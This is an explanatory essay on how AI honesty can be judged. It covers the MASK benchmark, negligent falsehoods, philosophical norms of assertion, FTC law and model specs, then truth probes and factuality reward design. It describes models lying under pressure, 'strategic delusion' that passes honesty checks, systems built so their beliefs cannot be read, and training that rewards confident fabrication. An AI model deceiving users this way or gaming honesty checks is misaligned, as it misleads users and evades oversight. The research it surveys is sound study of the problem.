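The MASK benchmark (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses the looser idea. It first asks a model a question in neutral settings to find out what the model believes, then puts it under pressure to answer differently, for example by giving it the role of a company's press officer. MASK counts a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one. It separately measures accuracy, which is whether the neutral answer is correct. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. If a model's neutral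 answers disagree with each other, MASK treats the model as having no belief on the matter, so a model that invents "Yale" today and "Harvard" tomorrow hasn't lied by this measure. MASK is a good test of lying under pressure, but a good score on it is no evidence that a model doesn't make things up.

The belief standard matches the way we usually judge people, since we don't call someone a liar for repeating a misprint. It also helps a developer decide what to fix. A model that sincerely gives the wrong year needs better information, while one that gives the wrong year to please a customer needs different training.

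Evans and colleagues nevertheless advise against enforcing honesty alone, mainly because it is hard to check. A developer who wanted to lie with impunity could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. Regulators could refuse to certify systems whose beliefs they can't read, but this might be expensive and restrictive enough to keep many developers away. It can also be unclear who lied when a system has many parts. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, the company has arguably lied although she hasn't. Similarly, when many AI systems are connected, there may be no identifiable speaker that disbelieved the statement.

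Evans and colleagues also worry that training would favour models that believe useful falsehoods, which they call "strategic delusion". Suppose a shop trains a sales model with one reward for making sales and another for passing an honesty check, and a false claim about a product sells well. A model that makes the claim while disbelieving it fails the check, but one that has come to believe it gets both rewards. A developer could also cause strategic delusion deliberately, by changing the model's beliefs only for conversations in which a falsehood would be useful.

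### Saying only what one has grounds for

The philosopher Paul Grice treated a lack of evidence as a separate fault from disbelief. He grouped two of the maxims he thought people rely on in conversation under the heading of quality: do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence. A speaker who sincerely repeats a rumour can break the second while keeping the first.

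This leads to the best argument for calling an unsupported assertion dishonest. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is following the maxims, so when someone flatly states "Bush studied at Tufts", they infer that the speaker is in a position to know. In the case of the lucky guess, the statement about Bush is true but that inference is false. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies this to language models, arguing that to assert something is to present oneself as having the standing to assert it. The argument depends on what listeners expect. A pub quiz contestant who shouts "Tufts!" misleads nobody, because everyone knows that contestants guess.

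Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that one should assert only what one knows. Suppose a friend buys one of a million lottery tickets. Before the draw, you can be 99.9999% sure that the ticket will lose, but it would be wrong to tell your friend flatly that it will. Williamson's explanation is that you don't know it will lose, however probable that is. His rule would also explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any statement.

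A sincere error breaks this rule, since nobody can know something false. Williamson accepts this and says that a speaker who had every reason to think they knew has a good excuse. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks the rule is too strict. Her own rule requires only that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, and that the speaker assert it partly for that reason. Under her rule, it is proper to repeat a misprint from a respectable book.

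Lackey's rule doesn't require the speaker to believe the claim. In one of her examples, a schoolteacher believes in creationism for religious reasons but teaches her class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence supports evolution. Lackey thinks the teacher does nothing wrong. A language model could be in a similar position if its training favoured one prime minister as the answer, but it reported the successor's name from a fresh search. The belief standard could make the model dishonest, but that seems a poor reason to object to a well-sourced answer.

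The standard applies to the wording of a claim as well as its content. DeVilling imagines a model that internally reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If it words every reply as "The answer is X", users receive 15 wrong answers with no warning. DeVilling proposes that the model answer plainly above 90% confidence, add a qualification between 60% and 80%, and put the uncertainty first below 60%, but leaves out the range from 80% to 90%. The lucky guess becomes unobjectionable if the model writes "I'd guess Tufts, since it's close to where he was born", because the wording no longer implies better grounds than the model has.

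### Not caring whether it is true

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third kind of fault. A bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether what they say is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Bullshit may turn out to be true, and it may mislead the audience only about what the speaker is trying to do.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT's makers designed it to produce text that looks like human writing, with no concern for whether it is true. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is any speech produced without regard for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, which doesn't require the program to have intentions.

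DeVilling attributes the indifference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer. According to DeVilling, raters prefer fluent and complete answers to admissions of ignorance, so the model learns to sound knowledgeable. In one example, a user asks for the time in Tokyo and a model without a clock answers 3:47 PM. It apologises only when the user points out that it has no access to real-time data. In another, a user asks for code that uses an imaginary library called FastJSON, and the model writes the code and adds that the library is much faster than the standard one.

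These are clear cases of assertion without grounds, but DeVilling goes too far in claiming that none of the preferences learned this way encode truth. Raters who notice a mistake can mark the answer down, and some developers also train models with rewards that check facts, as Chen and colleagues do. How indifferent a model is to truth therefore depends on how its developers trained it. DeVilling's opening example, in which a model tells a customer that "based on typical shipping times" a package "should" arrive in three to five business days, is also weaker than the one about Tokyo. The model has no tracking data, but it doesn't claim to have any, and a shop assistant might reasonably say the same.

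If indifference comes in degrees, researchers can try to measure it. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and colleagues propose an index:

*Bullshit index = 1 − |r|*

where *r* is the correlation between how probable the model takes a claim to be and whether it asserts the claim. A model that asserts what it thinks likely and denies what it thinks unlikely gets an index near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose statements follow its beliefs in reverse, just as Frankfurt's distinction requires. A model whose statements have nothing to do with its beliefs gets an index near 1.

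Liang and colleagues also sort bullshit into four kinds: empty rhetoric, weasel words, true statements that mislead, and unverified claims, which a speaker asserts without evidence or credible support. Their own test has 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, and they found that training on human feedback made bullshit more common. For unverified claims, a judge who sees only the text can tell that a model offered no evidence, but not whether it had any, and so cannot distinguish the well-grounded claim about Bush's committee from the invented one about Yale.

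Evans and colleagues use the word "lie" for much of what Frankfurt would have called bullshit, because their definition is based on indifference to the truth. They want to talk about AI lies without having to decide what a machine believes or intends, so they define a lie as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. To make this more precise, they imagine many slightly different situations. The statement is a lie if it changes with whatever would benefit the speaker and hardly at all with the facts.

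### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

Evans and colleagues base their main standard on falsehoods rather than lies. They start from the simplest rule, that an AI system should not state falsehoods. This rule avoids questions about what the system believes, why it made a statement or how a listener reacted. The system also almost never has to reveal anything, because it can stay silent. They then change the rule twice.

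Evans and colleagues make the first change because evaluators don't always know what is false. A rule against known falsehoods would let a model make up anything that nobody could refute, such as a detail about an obscure person's childhood. So they replace "known to be false" with "unacceptably likely to be false", and call such statements suspected falsehoods. What counts as unacceptable depends on the context and can change as AI improves. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than is warranted.

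The earlier claim about a court case missing from a near-complete register is a suspected falsehood by any sensible threshold. The claim about the obscure person, which is still 70% likely to be true, might count as a suspected falsehood in a reference work but be acceptable in a casual chat, especially with "probably" in front of it.

The second change is needed because the system making the statement can't always know either. If all the information it had suggested that a claim was true, Evans and colleagues think it unfair to penalise the claim. They therefore count a suspected falsehood only if it is negligent, meaning that the system could feasibly have determined that the statement was unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators should consider what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the subject, and what standards of evidence apply, which may vary by field.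 They should ignore why the system made the statement.

The result is the "negligent suspected-falsehood", usually shortened to "negligent falsehood". The same mistake can be negligent for one system but not for another. A model with no search tool, whose only information about Bush's birth is the misprint, is not negligent if it answers 1891. A model that can search the web but gives the same answer without checking may be negligent. Because the test depends on what current AI can do, developers would have to meet a higher standard as the technology improved.

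A model can't be held responsible for a negligent falsehood, so someone else must be. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible if the system was poorly designed to be truthful, or the person directing the system if that person caused it to mislead. If a third party fed the system false information, there was probably no negligence and nobody should be punished.

### The four cases compared

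The table applies each standard to the four statements about Bush, assuming the model had no belief about where he studied.

| Standard | Lucky guess (Tufts) | Well-grounded claim (committee) | Invention (Yale) | Sincere error (1891) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary supports it | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| It is true | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| The speaker believes it | fails | passes | fails | passes |
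| It contradicts none of the speaker's beliefs | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| The speaker knows it (Williamson) | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| It is reasonable to believe (Lackey) | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| The speaker cares whether it is true (Frankfurt) | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| It is not a negligent falsehood (Evans and colleagues) | passes, if evaluators can confirm it | passes | fails | passes, unless the model could easily have checked |

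The well-grounded claim fails only when the standard is support from one dictionary. A claim's absence from a reference is therefore no reason by itself to accuse a speaker of dishonesty. The invented claim fails every standard except the weak version of the belief standard, which a speaker can satisfy by having no opinion about anything.

A lucky guess is harder to judge because it satisfies someone who cares only about the answer's accuracy, but not someone who has to decide whether to trust the speaker's next answer. If a model guesses ten people's universities and gets one right, nine guesses fail under a truth standard and one passes, although the model did the same thing each time. Evaluators will still notice the habit if they score enough answers, but not if they look at only one.

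The standards of belief, reasonable belief and concern for truth lead to the same verdicts on all four statements, but they differ on other cases. A man who sincerely repeats a rumour he has no good reason to trust meets the standard of belief but not that of reasonable belief. Lackey's teacher has good grounds for what she says but does not believe it. A student who fills an essay with whatever sounds learned may include a sentence that he believes and could have justified. He fails only Frankfurt's standard, concern for truth, because he would have written the sentence whether or not it was true.

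"Dishonest" seems too strong a word for the man with the rumour, and "careless" is closer. "Dishonest" fits better when a speaker knows they have no grounds for a claim but words it as if they had, because they are then knowingly misleading the listener about their grounds. Whether a language model's invention is dishonest in this sense depends on whether anything in the model registers that it is guessing.

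### Advertising without a reasonable basis

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. It set out this rule in 1972, in a case about a sunburn treatment made by Pfizer. If a company claims that a cream relieves pain within a minute but has never tested it, the advertisement can be unlawful even if nobody has shown that the cream doesn't work.

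The FTC's reasoning resembles the argument from Grice. Consumers assume that an advertiser has some grounds for a factual claim, so one that has none misleads them about that, whether or not the cream works. An advertiser that mentions a particular kind of proof, such as clinical trials, must have it. In other cases, how much evidence is reasonable depends on factors including the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. Evidence found after publication generally comes too late, so an advertiser that guesses can break the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

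In American law, the burden of proof depends on who complains about an advertisement. A public regulator can object that the advertiser lacked grounds for a claim, but a competitor suing under the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets companies sue each other over advertising, usually has to show that the claim is false or misleading. A lack of evidence for the claim isn't normally enough.

Two differences make the FTC's rule hard to apply to language models. An advertiser publishes a limited number of claims about a product that it makes and can test, while a chatbot may make dozens of claims in one answer on a subject its developer has never considered. The advertiser also profits directly when people believe the claim. The comparison is closest for a chatbot that recommends products. Neither the regulator nor the competitor has to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive anyone, so these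 laws determine whether a company may make an unsupported claim, not whether the claim is dishonest.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, treats lies and unsupported claims separately (OpenAI, 2025). Under the heading "Do not lie", it forbids "intentionally untrue statements" and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It allows a model to invent official statistics for a user's satirical article, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

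Other rules cover a model that makes an unsupported claim without intending an untruth. Under "Express uncertainty", models should communicate doubt whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and more so when a mistake would be serious. Under another rule, in a chapter about doing good work, they should make sure their factual claims are correct and omit uncertain details that aren't essential. A model writing a short biography of Bush should therefore leave out the university if it is unsure. If the user asks where Bush studied, the detail is essential, and the model should look it up, hedge or admit that it can't give a confident answer.

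The rules also differ in strength. "Do not lie" is a user-level principle, which only explicit instructions can override. "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, a weaker default that context alone can override. So although both appear in the chapter on honesty, OpenAI treated lying as more serious than making an unsupported claim.

In one of its examples, a model asked how many large animal species died out in the last ice age may answer "over 100" but not "127", which is more precise than the model can support. In a second example, a model asked why one company wants to buy another should separate what reports suggest from its own speculation, and add that neither company has confirmed anything. Stating a motive as fact and replying only that it's hard to say are both violations.

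The same document ranks the possible outcomes of answering a question, from best to worst:

1. a right answer stated with confidence;
2. a right answer with a hedge;
3. declining to answer;
4. a mistake with a hedge;
5. a mistake stated with confidence.

This ranking puts a lucky guess stated flatly in first place, although the rule on uncertainty would have required a hedge. The rule depends on the grounds the model had for its answer, not on whether the answer was right. The ranking also doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge. Suppose the first four outcomes score 10, 8, 0 and −4 points. If a confident wrong answer scores −20, a flat answer does better on average than a hedged one only when the chance of being right is above 89%. If it scores −6, the threshold falls to 50%. Both sets of scores fit OpenAI's order.

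OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" in users' questions, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The wording distinguishes false premises from unsupported ones. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* then announced a larger reorganisation in October around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That covers a model's grounds as well as its beliefs, so a model that makes up a university for Bush isn't being truthful about what it knows, even if the university turns out to be right.

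Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Many hard cases involve unsupported claims, such as whether to state a detail that the user wants and the model is 85% sure of. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

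Anthropic calls its equivalent document, written for its model Claude, a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful, which means sincerely asserting only what it believes, and calibrated, which means conveying no more and no less confidence than it has. Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty, so Claude fails to be honest if it confidently states something it is unsure of, even if it doesn't think the statement is false. Like OpenAI, Anthropic exempts speech that nobody would take as sincere, such as role-play. Mowshowitz sees a broader difference in approach, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue.

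Both companies forbid deliberate falsehood and ask for wording that matches how sure the model is. Neither document uses agreement with a particular reference as the test of honesty.

### If models have no beliefs

Many people object that the concept of honesty doesn't apply to a language model, because it predicts text and has no beliefs. If they are right, the belief standard doesn't distinguish the invention about Yale from the well-grounded claim about the committee. Under Evans and colleagues' formal definition, a system that makes statements but has no beliefs is always dishonest, even when it writes that Paris is in France. Under the looser definition, such a system can never be dishonest, because it has no beliefs to contradict.

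Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had beliefs, but expected the idea to become useful for later systems. They don't commit to a method of ascribing beliefs, but suggest that a good one would pick out beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. MASK relies on consistent answers to neutral questions, which meets only part of this standard. A model could answer a neutral question the same way every time because training fixed that answer, while its behaviour elsewhere depended on something different.

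DeVilling agrees with the objectors that models have no beliefs but denies that this matters. People use a model's output as information, so we can ask whether the wording of a claim goes beyond the evidence the model had, without attributing mental states to it. For some claims this is easy to check. A model that states the time in Tokyo without consulting a clock, or a delivery date without opening the tracking page, has no grounds for its answer, and we can confirm this from a log of the tools it used.

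Finding what supports a claim is much harder when the claim comes from memory. Even a complete list of the training texts about Bush wouldn't show which of them affected the answer. People have a milder version of this problem. Most of us can't remember where we learned that Paris is the capital of France, but we still count as knowing it because our memory for such facts is reliable. Evaluators could treat models the same way by collecting many claims of one kind, such as which universities little-known engineers attended, and counting how many of those the model states without hedging are true. If 95% are, the model's memory is decent support for the next one. The model is guessing if only 10% are, and a correct answer about Tufts is then luck.

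This method needs a good reference for the sample, though not for every later claim. It also relies on the model's record on a type of question, so it can't show whether there was any sign in a particular case that the model was about to make something up. Researchers have looked for such signs inside the models.

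## Do language models represent "unknown" separately from "false"?

If a model states that Vannevar Bush was an undergraduate at Yale, it may hold the information that he studied at Tufts, or it may hold no information about his education and have guessed. A test of honesty based on belief has to distinguish these cases, because the model contradicts its beliefs only in the first.

The sentence about Yale is the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for a difference inside the model. A test that can only sort claims into "believed" and "disbelieved" will misjudge a model that is guessing, because it will classify the model as lying or not lying depending on which category it puts the guess in.

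### How a linear probe works

When a model reads a sentence, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and revises that list at every layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, then adds up the results and a constant *b*:

*score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b*

To train a probe for truth, researchers run the model on thousands of statements they know to be true or false and record the activations. They choose the probe's weights so that true statements score above zero and false ones below, and test the probe on new statements. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along that direction.

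If a probe does well, the activations contain something correlated with truth. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, or that the probe detects truth itself. If all the true statements in the training set were about France and none of the false ones were, the probe might only detect whether a statement is about France.

A two-way probe has no label for claims that the model represents as neither true nor false. We might expect such claims to score close to zero, halfway between true and false. A single scale would then be enough to represent "unknown" without a separate signal.

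### Adding a third label

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The paper was accepted for the 2026 EMNLP conference on language processing. It defines three states by how strongly the knowledge a model acquired in training, *K*, supports a statement *φ* and its negation:

- true, if *P(φ | K) ≥ ζ*;
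- false, if *P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ*;
- neither, if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

The definition doesn't set values for *ζ* and *ξ*. If both are 0.9, a model that gives Yale a probability of 30% counts as having no view, because the 70% against Yale isn't enough for disbelief.

To get statements on which a model could have no view, the researchers invented places, drugs, diseases and words:

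| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging." |

A program generated the names by learning which short groups of letters follow one another in real names. The researchers then removed any that turned out to exist. Of 500 invented cities, 219 remained after they checked a geographical database and Google. About half of the statements in each dataset contain "not", so a probe can't succeed just by matching cities to countries.

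Their probe, sAwMIL, reads the whole sentence, because the word that settles a statement may not be the last token. Nothing in "The city of Riga is in" is true or false until "Latvia" arrives. Training has three steps:

1. A classifier learns from whole sentences which tokens best distinguish, for example, true statements from all others.
2. The program keeps the label "true" only for the highest-scoring tokens in the part of the sentence that settles the matter.
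3. A second classifier learns from the relabelled tokens.

The researchers train one such probe for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither", and convert the three scores into probabilities. They use statements held back from training to decide which labels to rule out, so that the remaining labels include the right one at least 90% of the time on average. The combined probe abstains unless exactly one label remains.

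The table shows the results for the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model tested. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect labelling and 0 for labelling no better than chance.

| Method | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Two-way probe, with abstentions counted as "neither" | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
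| Simple three-way probe, reading the last token | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| sAwMIL | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the third label. sAwMIL's scores leave out the statements on which it abstained. When it had to label every statement, it averaged 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87 across the 16 models, about the same as the simple three-way probe. Its main advantage is that it works without being told which tokens to use. The simple probe's score for cities fell from 0.98 to 0.38 when it had to use every token.

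The two-way probe often labelled invented statements true or false with high confidence. In Llama 3 8B, most statements about invented cities scored as clearly true or clearly false. This is evidence against the single scale, on which they should have scored near the middle. A lie detector built on such a probe could therefore report a belief where the model has none. However, the comparison favours the three-way probes, because they were trained on invented statements and the two-way probe was not.

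Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that truth and falsehood are not exact opposites. sAwMIL's directions for "true" and "false" spanned 1.93 dimensions by a measure called effective rank, whereas opposite directions would span only one. But this finding isn't independent of the result about "neither". The probe for "true" has to separate true statements from invented ones as well as from false ones, so its direction will tilt if the invented statements lie off the line between true and false.

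### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar names?

Every "neither" statement in these datasets contains made-up names, and the true and false ones contain none. A probe could therefore score well by detecting unfamiliar names, regardless of what the model has learned about the claim. The researchers want further checks on whether made-up names are a good stand-in for missing knowledge.

Two details of the design make this worry more serious. For the medical data, the researchers kept a real drug and disease only if both names appeared in lists of words from widely used texts, which widened the gap in familiarity between real and invented names. They also took the labels "true" and "false" from databases, without checking what each model had learned. A small model may have learned nothing about PR-104, an obscure drug for treating tumours, but the statement about it is still labelled true. The probe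 is therefore trained to reserve "neither" for invented names, even when the model has learned just as little about a real one.

Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others, with average scores from 0.63 for those trained on cities to 0.81 for those trained on words. The signal therefore isn't specific to geography or medicine, but it could still reflect unfamiliar names, which all three datasets contain.

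Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), a team that includes both researchers from the *Trilemma* paper, added statements about fictional things in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. One example is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." These statements have no truth value in the real world, but SpongeBob's home town probably appears many times in the models' training data. For comparison, the team also made a new set of invented names with the same mix of letter pairs as the fictional ones.

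They then tested how much each kind of statement disturbed 21 models' judgements of real facts. In one version, they put 100 fictional or invented statements into the prompt and asked whether a real fact was correct. In the other, they retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled "true". In both cases they counted the facts that had been judged true before and no longer were. These are the median shares for the prompts:

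| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns from real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns from fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Invented statements were more disruptive than fictional ones even when their letter patterns matched, so odd spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This effect was weaker for medicine. But a name can have ordinary letter pairs and still be new to the model, so the experiment separates strange spelling from unfamiliarity but leaves open whether the models respond to the unfamiliar name or to their lack of knowledge about it. It also counts switches to "false" and to "neither true nor false" together, although an honesty test needs to distinguish them.

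The facts that models stopped treating as true were often obscure or ambiguous. One was that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio. This suggests that models treat claims as true to varying degrees, and that a test with discrete labels will be least reliable for claims that a model treats as true only weakly.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, avoided some of these problems by using real basketball players, films, cities and songs, and checking what the models knew about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the cases in between.

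To find the signals, they used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activations down into a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. In two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The clearest were in the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of name. The "unknown" direction was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

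The signal responds to more than strange spelling. It was active on "Michael Joordan", but also on "Wilson Brown", an invented player with two ordinary names, and on the film title "20 Angry Men", though not on "12 Angry Men". The words in "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men" had all appeared in the model's training data, but not in those combinations.

Recognising a name is still different from knowing a particular fact about the person. A model may have read a great deal about Vannevar Bush and nothing about where he studied. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that signals for "can't answer" were active by default whenever a user asked something, and that signals for familiar names suppressed them. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. Asked for a paper by the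 famous AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the familiar-name signals, which partly suppressed the "can't answer" signals. When the researchers weakened the familiar-name signals enough, the model declined to answer.

The Yale claim could arise in the same way. The name Bush would be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model would then supply a plausible university. A detector for unknown names would miss this kind of made-up answer.

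Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal tied to the question as a whole. In a small Gemma chat model, they found a direction that was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". When they compared a random wrong answer with a random right one, the direction was stronger just before the wrong answer about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is useful for deciding which answers to check, but far too weak to justify accusing a model of knowingly guessing. It also doesn't show whether the model had no view or held a false belief with some doubt, since both can lead to a wrong answer.

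### Does the signal affect the answer?

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the model's activations along a direction while it runs, a method called steering, and check whether the output changes.

For names, Gemma 2 2B has an internal "unknown" direction that affects whether it refuses to answer. Strengthening this direction made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, an unknown name, though on average it reduced refusals only slightly. Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to components that normally retrieve facts about a name. These components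 attended less to the name when the "unknown" direction was strong.

These experiments used strong interventions, about twice the size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models. In Anthropic's experiments, strengthening the signals for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude refuse a question about Michael Jordan. Natural variation in such signals may therefore matter less than the most striking examples suggest.

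A model's answers about its own knowledge can also fail to match the signal. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, and steering changed this only a little.

There is less evidence for the three-way probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models along the direction for "true", and in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, this changed the probabilities of the correct word and a random word differently. They didn't steer along the direction for "neither", so their experiment doesn't show whether that signal affects what a model writes.

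The experiment with fictional statements can't settle this either. Retraining the probe changed its classification of less than 8% of real facts, while statements in the prompt often changed the model's answer on about half. These percentages measure different things, because retraining a probe leaves the model untouched, whereas adding statements to the prompt changes what the model is processing. They therefore don't show that the model's beliefs held steady while its answers shifted.

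### Experiments that would separate the explanations

If the "neither" signal indicates missing knowledge, it should appear for familiar names when the model lacks the fact and disappear for invented names when the model has it. The table lists the label a probe should assign under each explanation.

| Test | The signal marks unfamiliar names | The signal marks missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about a famous person that the model can't settle, such as where Bush studied | true or false | neither |
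| A claim about Staakess, after a passage that gives its location | neither | true or false |
| "Staakess is a city or it is not a city" | neither | true |
| A claim about the location of Staakess, after training that often repeats the name but never gives the location | true or false | neither |

The test with a famous person is the most relevant to honesty, because a model is likely to invent something there. Researchers would need to test each model's knowledge by questioning it repeatedly, as Ferrando and colleagues did for names, instead of taking the labels from a database. If they also included false claims that the model confidently rejects, the test would show whether "unknown" and "false" remain separate when every name is familiar.

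Larger models need the same tests. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that their results may not apply to models outside the range they studied, and all 16 of their models date from 2024. A larger model has learned more names, so a signal for unfamiliar names would be active less often, but the model would still lack some facts about familiar ones.

Steering a model along the "neither" direction would show whether the signal affects what the model writes. When asked whether Riga is in Latvia, a model steered towards "false" should answer "no". If "unknown" has a separate role, a model steered towards "neither" should answer "I don't know".

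## What do models learn when training penalises unsupported claims?

A model that has some internal sign that it is guessing may still guess if training rewards guessing. How the reward treats unsupported claims partly determines whether the model guesses.

### Three rules for scoring a claim

As an illustration, suppose a model can make a claim or leave it out, and leaving it out scores 0. The claim is true with probability *p*. The grader uses the general encyclopedia from the earlier example, which confirms 60% of true claims (*c* = 0.6), contradicts 40% of false ones (*d* = 0.4) and contains no errors. The claim is supported with probability 0.6*p*, contradicted with probability 0.4(1 − *p*), and otherwise unsupported.

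| Rule | Average reward | Surely true | 80% likely | Surely false | Worth making if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if supported, −1 otherwise | 1.2*p* − 1 | 0.20 | −0.04 | −1.00 | *p* > 0.83 |
| −1 if contradicted, +1 otherwise | 0.2 + 0.8*p* | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.20 | always |
| +1 if supported, −1 if contradicted, 0 if unsupported | *p* − 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 | *p* > 0.4 |

Under the support-only rule, a claim that is 80% likely to be true has a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance of being supported, which is below one half, so the model does better by withholding it. If the encyclopedia confirmed fewer than half of all true claims, the model would do better by withholding even claims it was certain of.

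If only contradicted claims lose a point, even a claim that the model rates as certainly false earns 0.2 points on average, because the encyclopedia doesn't contradict most false claims.

The rule that gives unsupported claims 0 has a break-even point at *p* = *d*/(*c* + *d*), or 0.4. This is lenient, since it rewards some claims that are more likely false than true, but a developer could move the break-even point to 0.8 by raising the penalty for a contradicted claim from 1 to 6.

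That adjustment stops helping when the reference has little on the subject. For the obscure person in the earlier example, *c* was 0.05 and *d* was 0.03. Under the three-way rule, a claim about that person scores 0.05 if it is surely true and −0.03 if it is surely false, so the model gets almost no guidance. The support-only rule subtracts at least 0.9 for any claim about the person, so the model learns to say nothing about obscure people. It learns to say anything about them under the contradiction-only rule, which adds at least 0.94 for any claim.

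In practice, most developers score whole answers instead of adding up points claim by claim, which changes the incentives again.

### Rewarding the share of supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward based on VeriScore, which merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one label. For an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, the reward is

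*R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W*

where *W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much detail and relevance count.

The extra 1 in the denominator helps by penalising answers that make very few claims. With plain precision, an answer consisting only of "Bush was American" gets full marks. With the extra 1, it gets 1/2, while an answer with six supported claims and no others gets 6/7. The answer with six supported claims out of ten gets 6/11, or 0.55.

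On average, adding a claim raises this first term when the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the term's current value. The model should therefore leave the 80% likely claim out of the ten-claim answer, because its chance of support is only 0.48. A claim that is certain to be supported always raises the score, even if nobody wanted that information.

The researchers trained versions of the model with different weights on each term to see what each term did. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

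| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | "Not supported" claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
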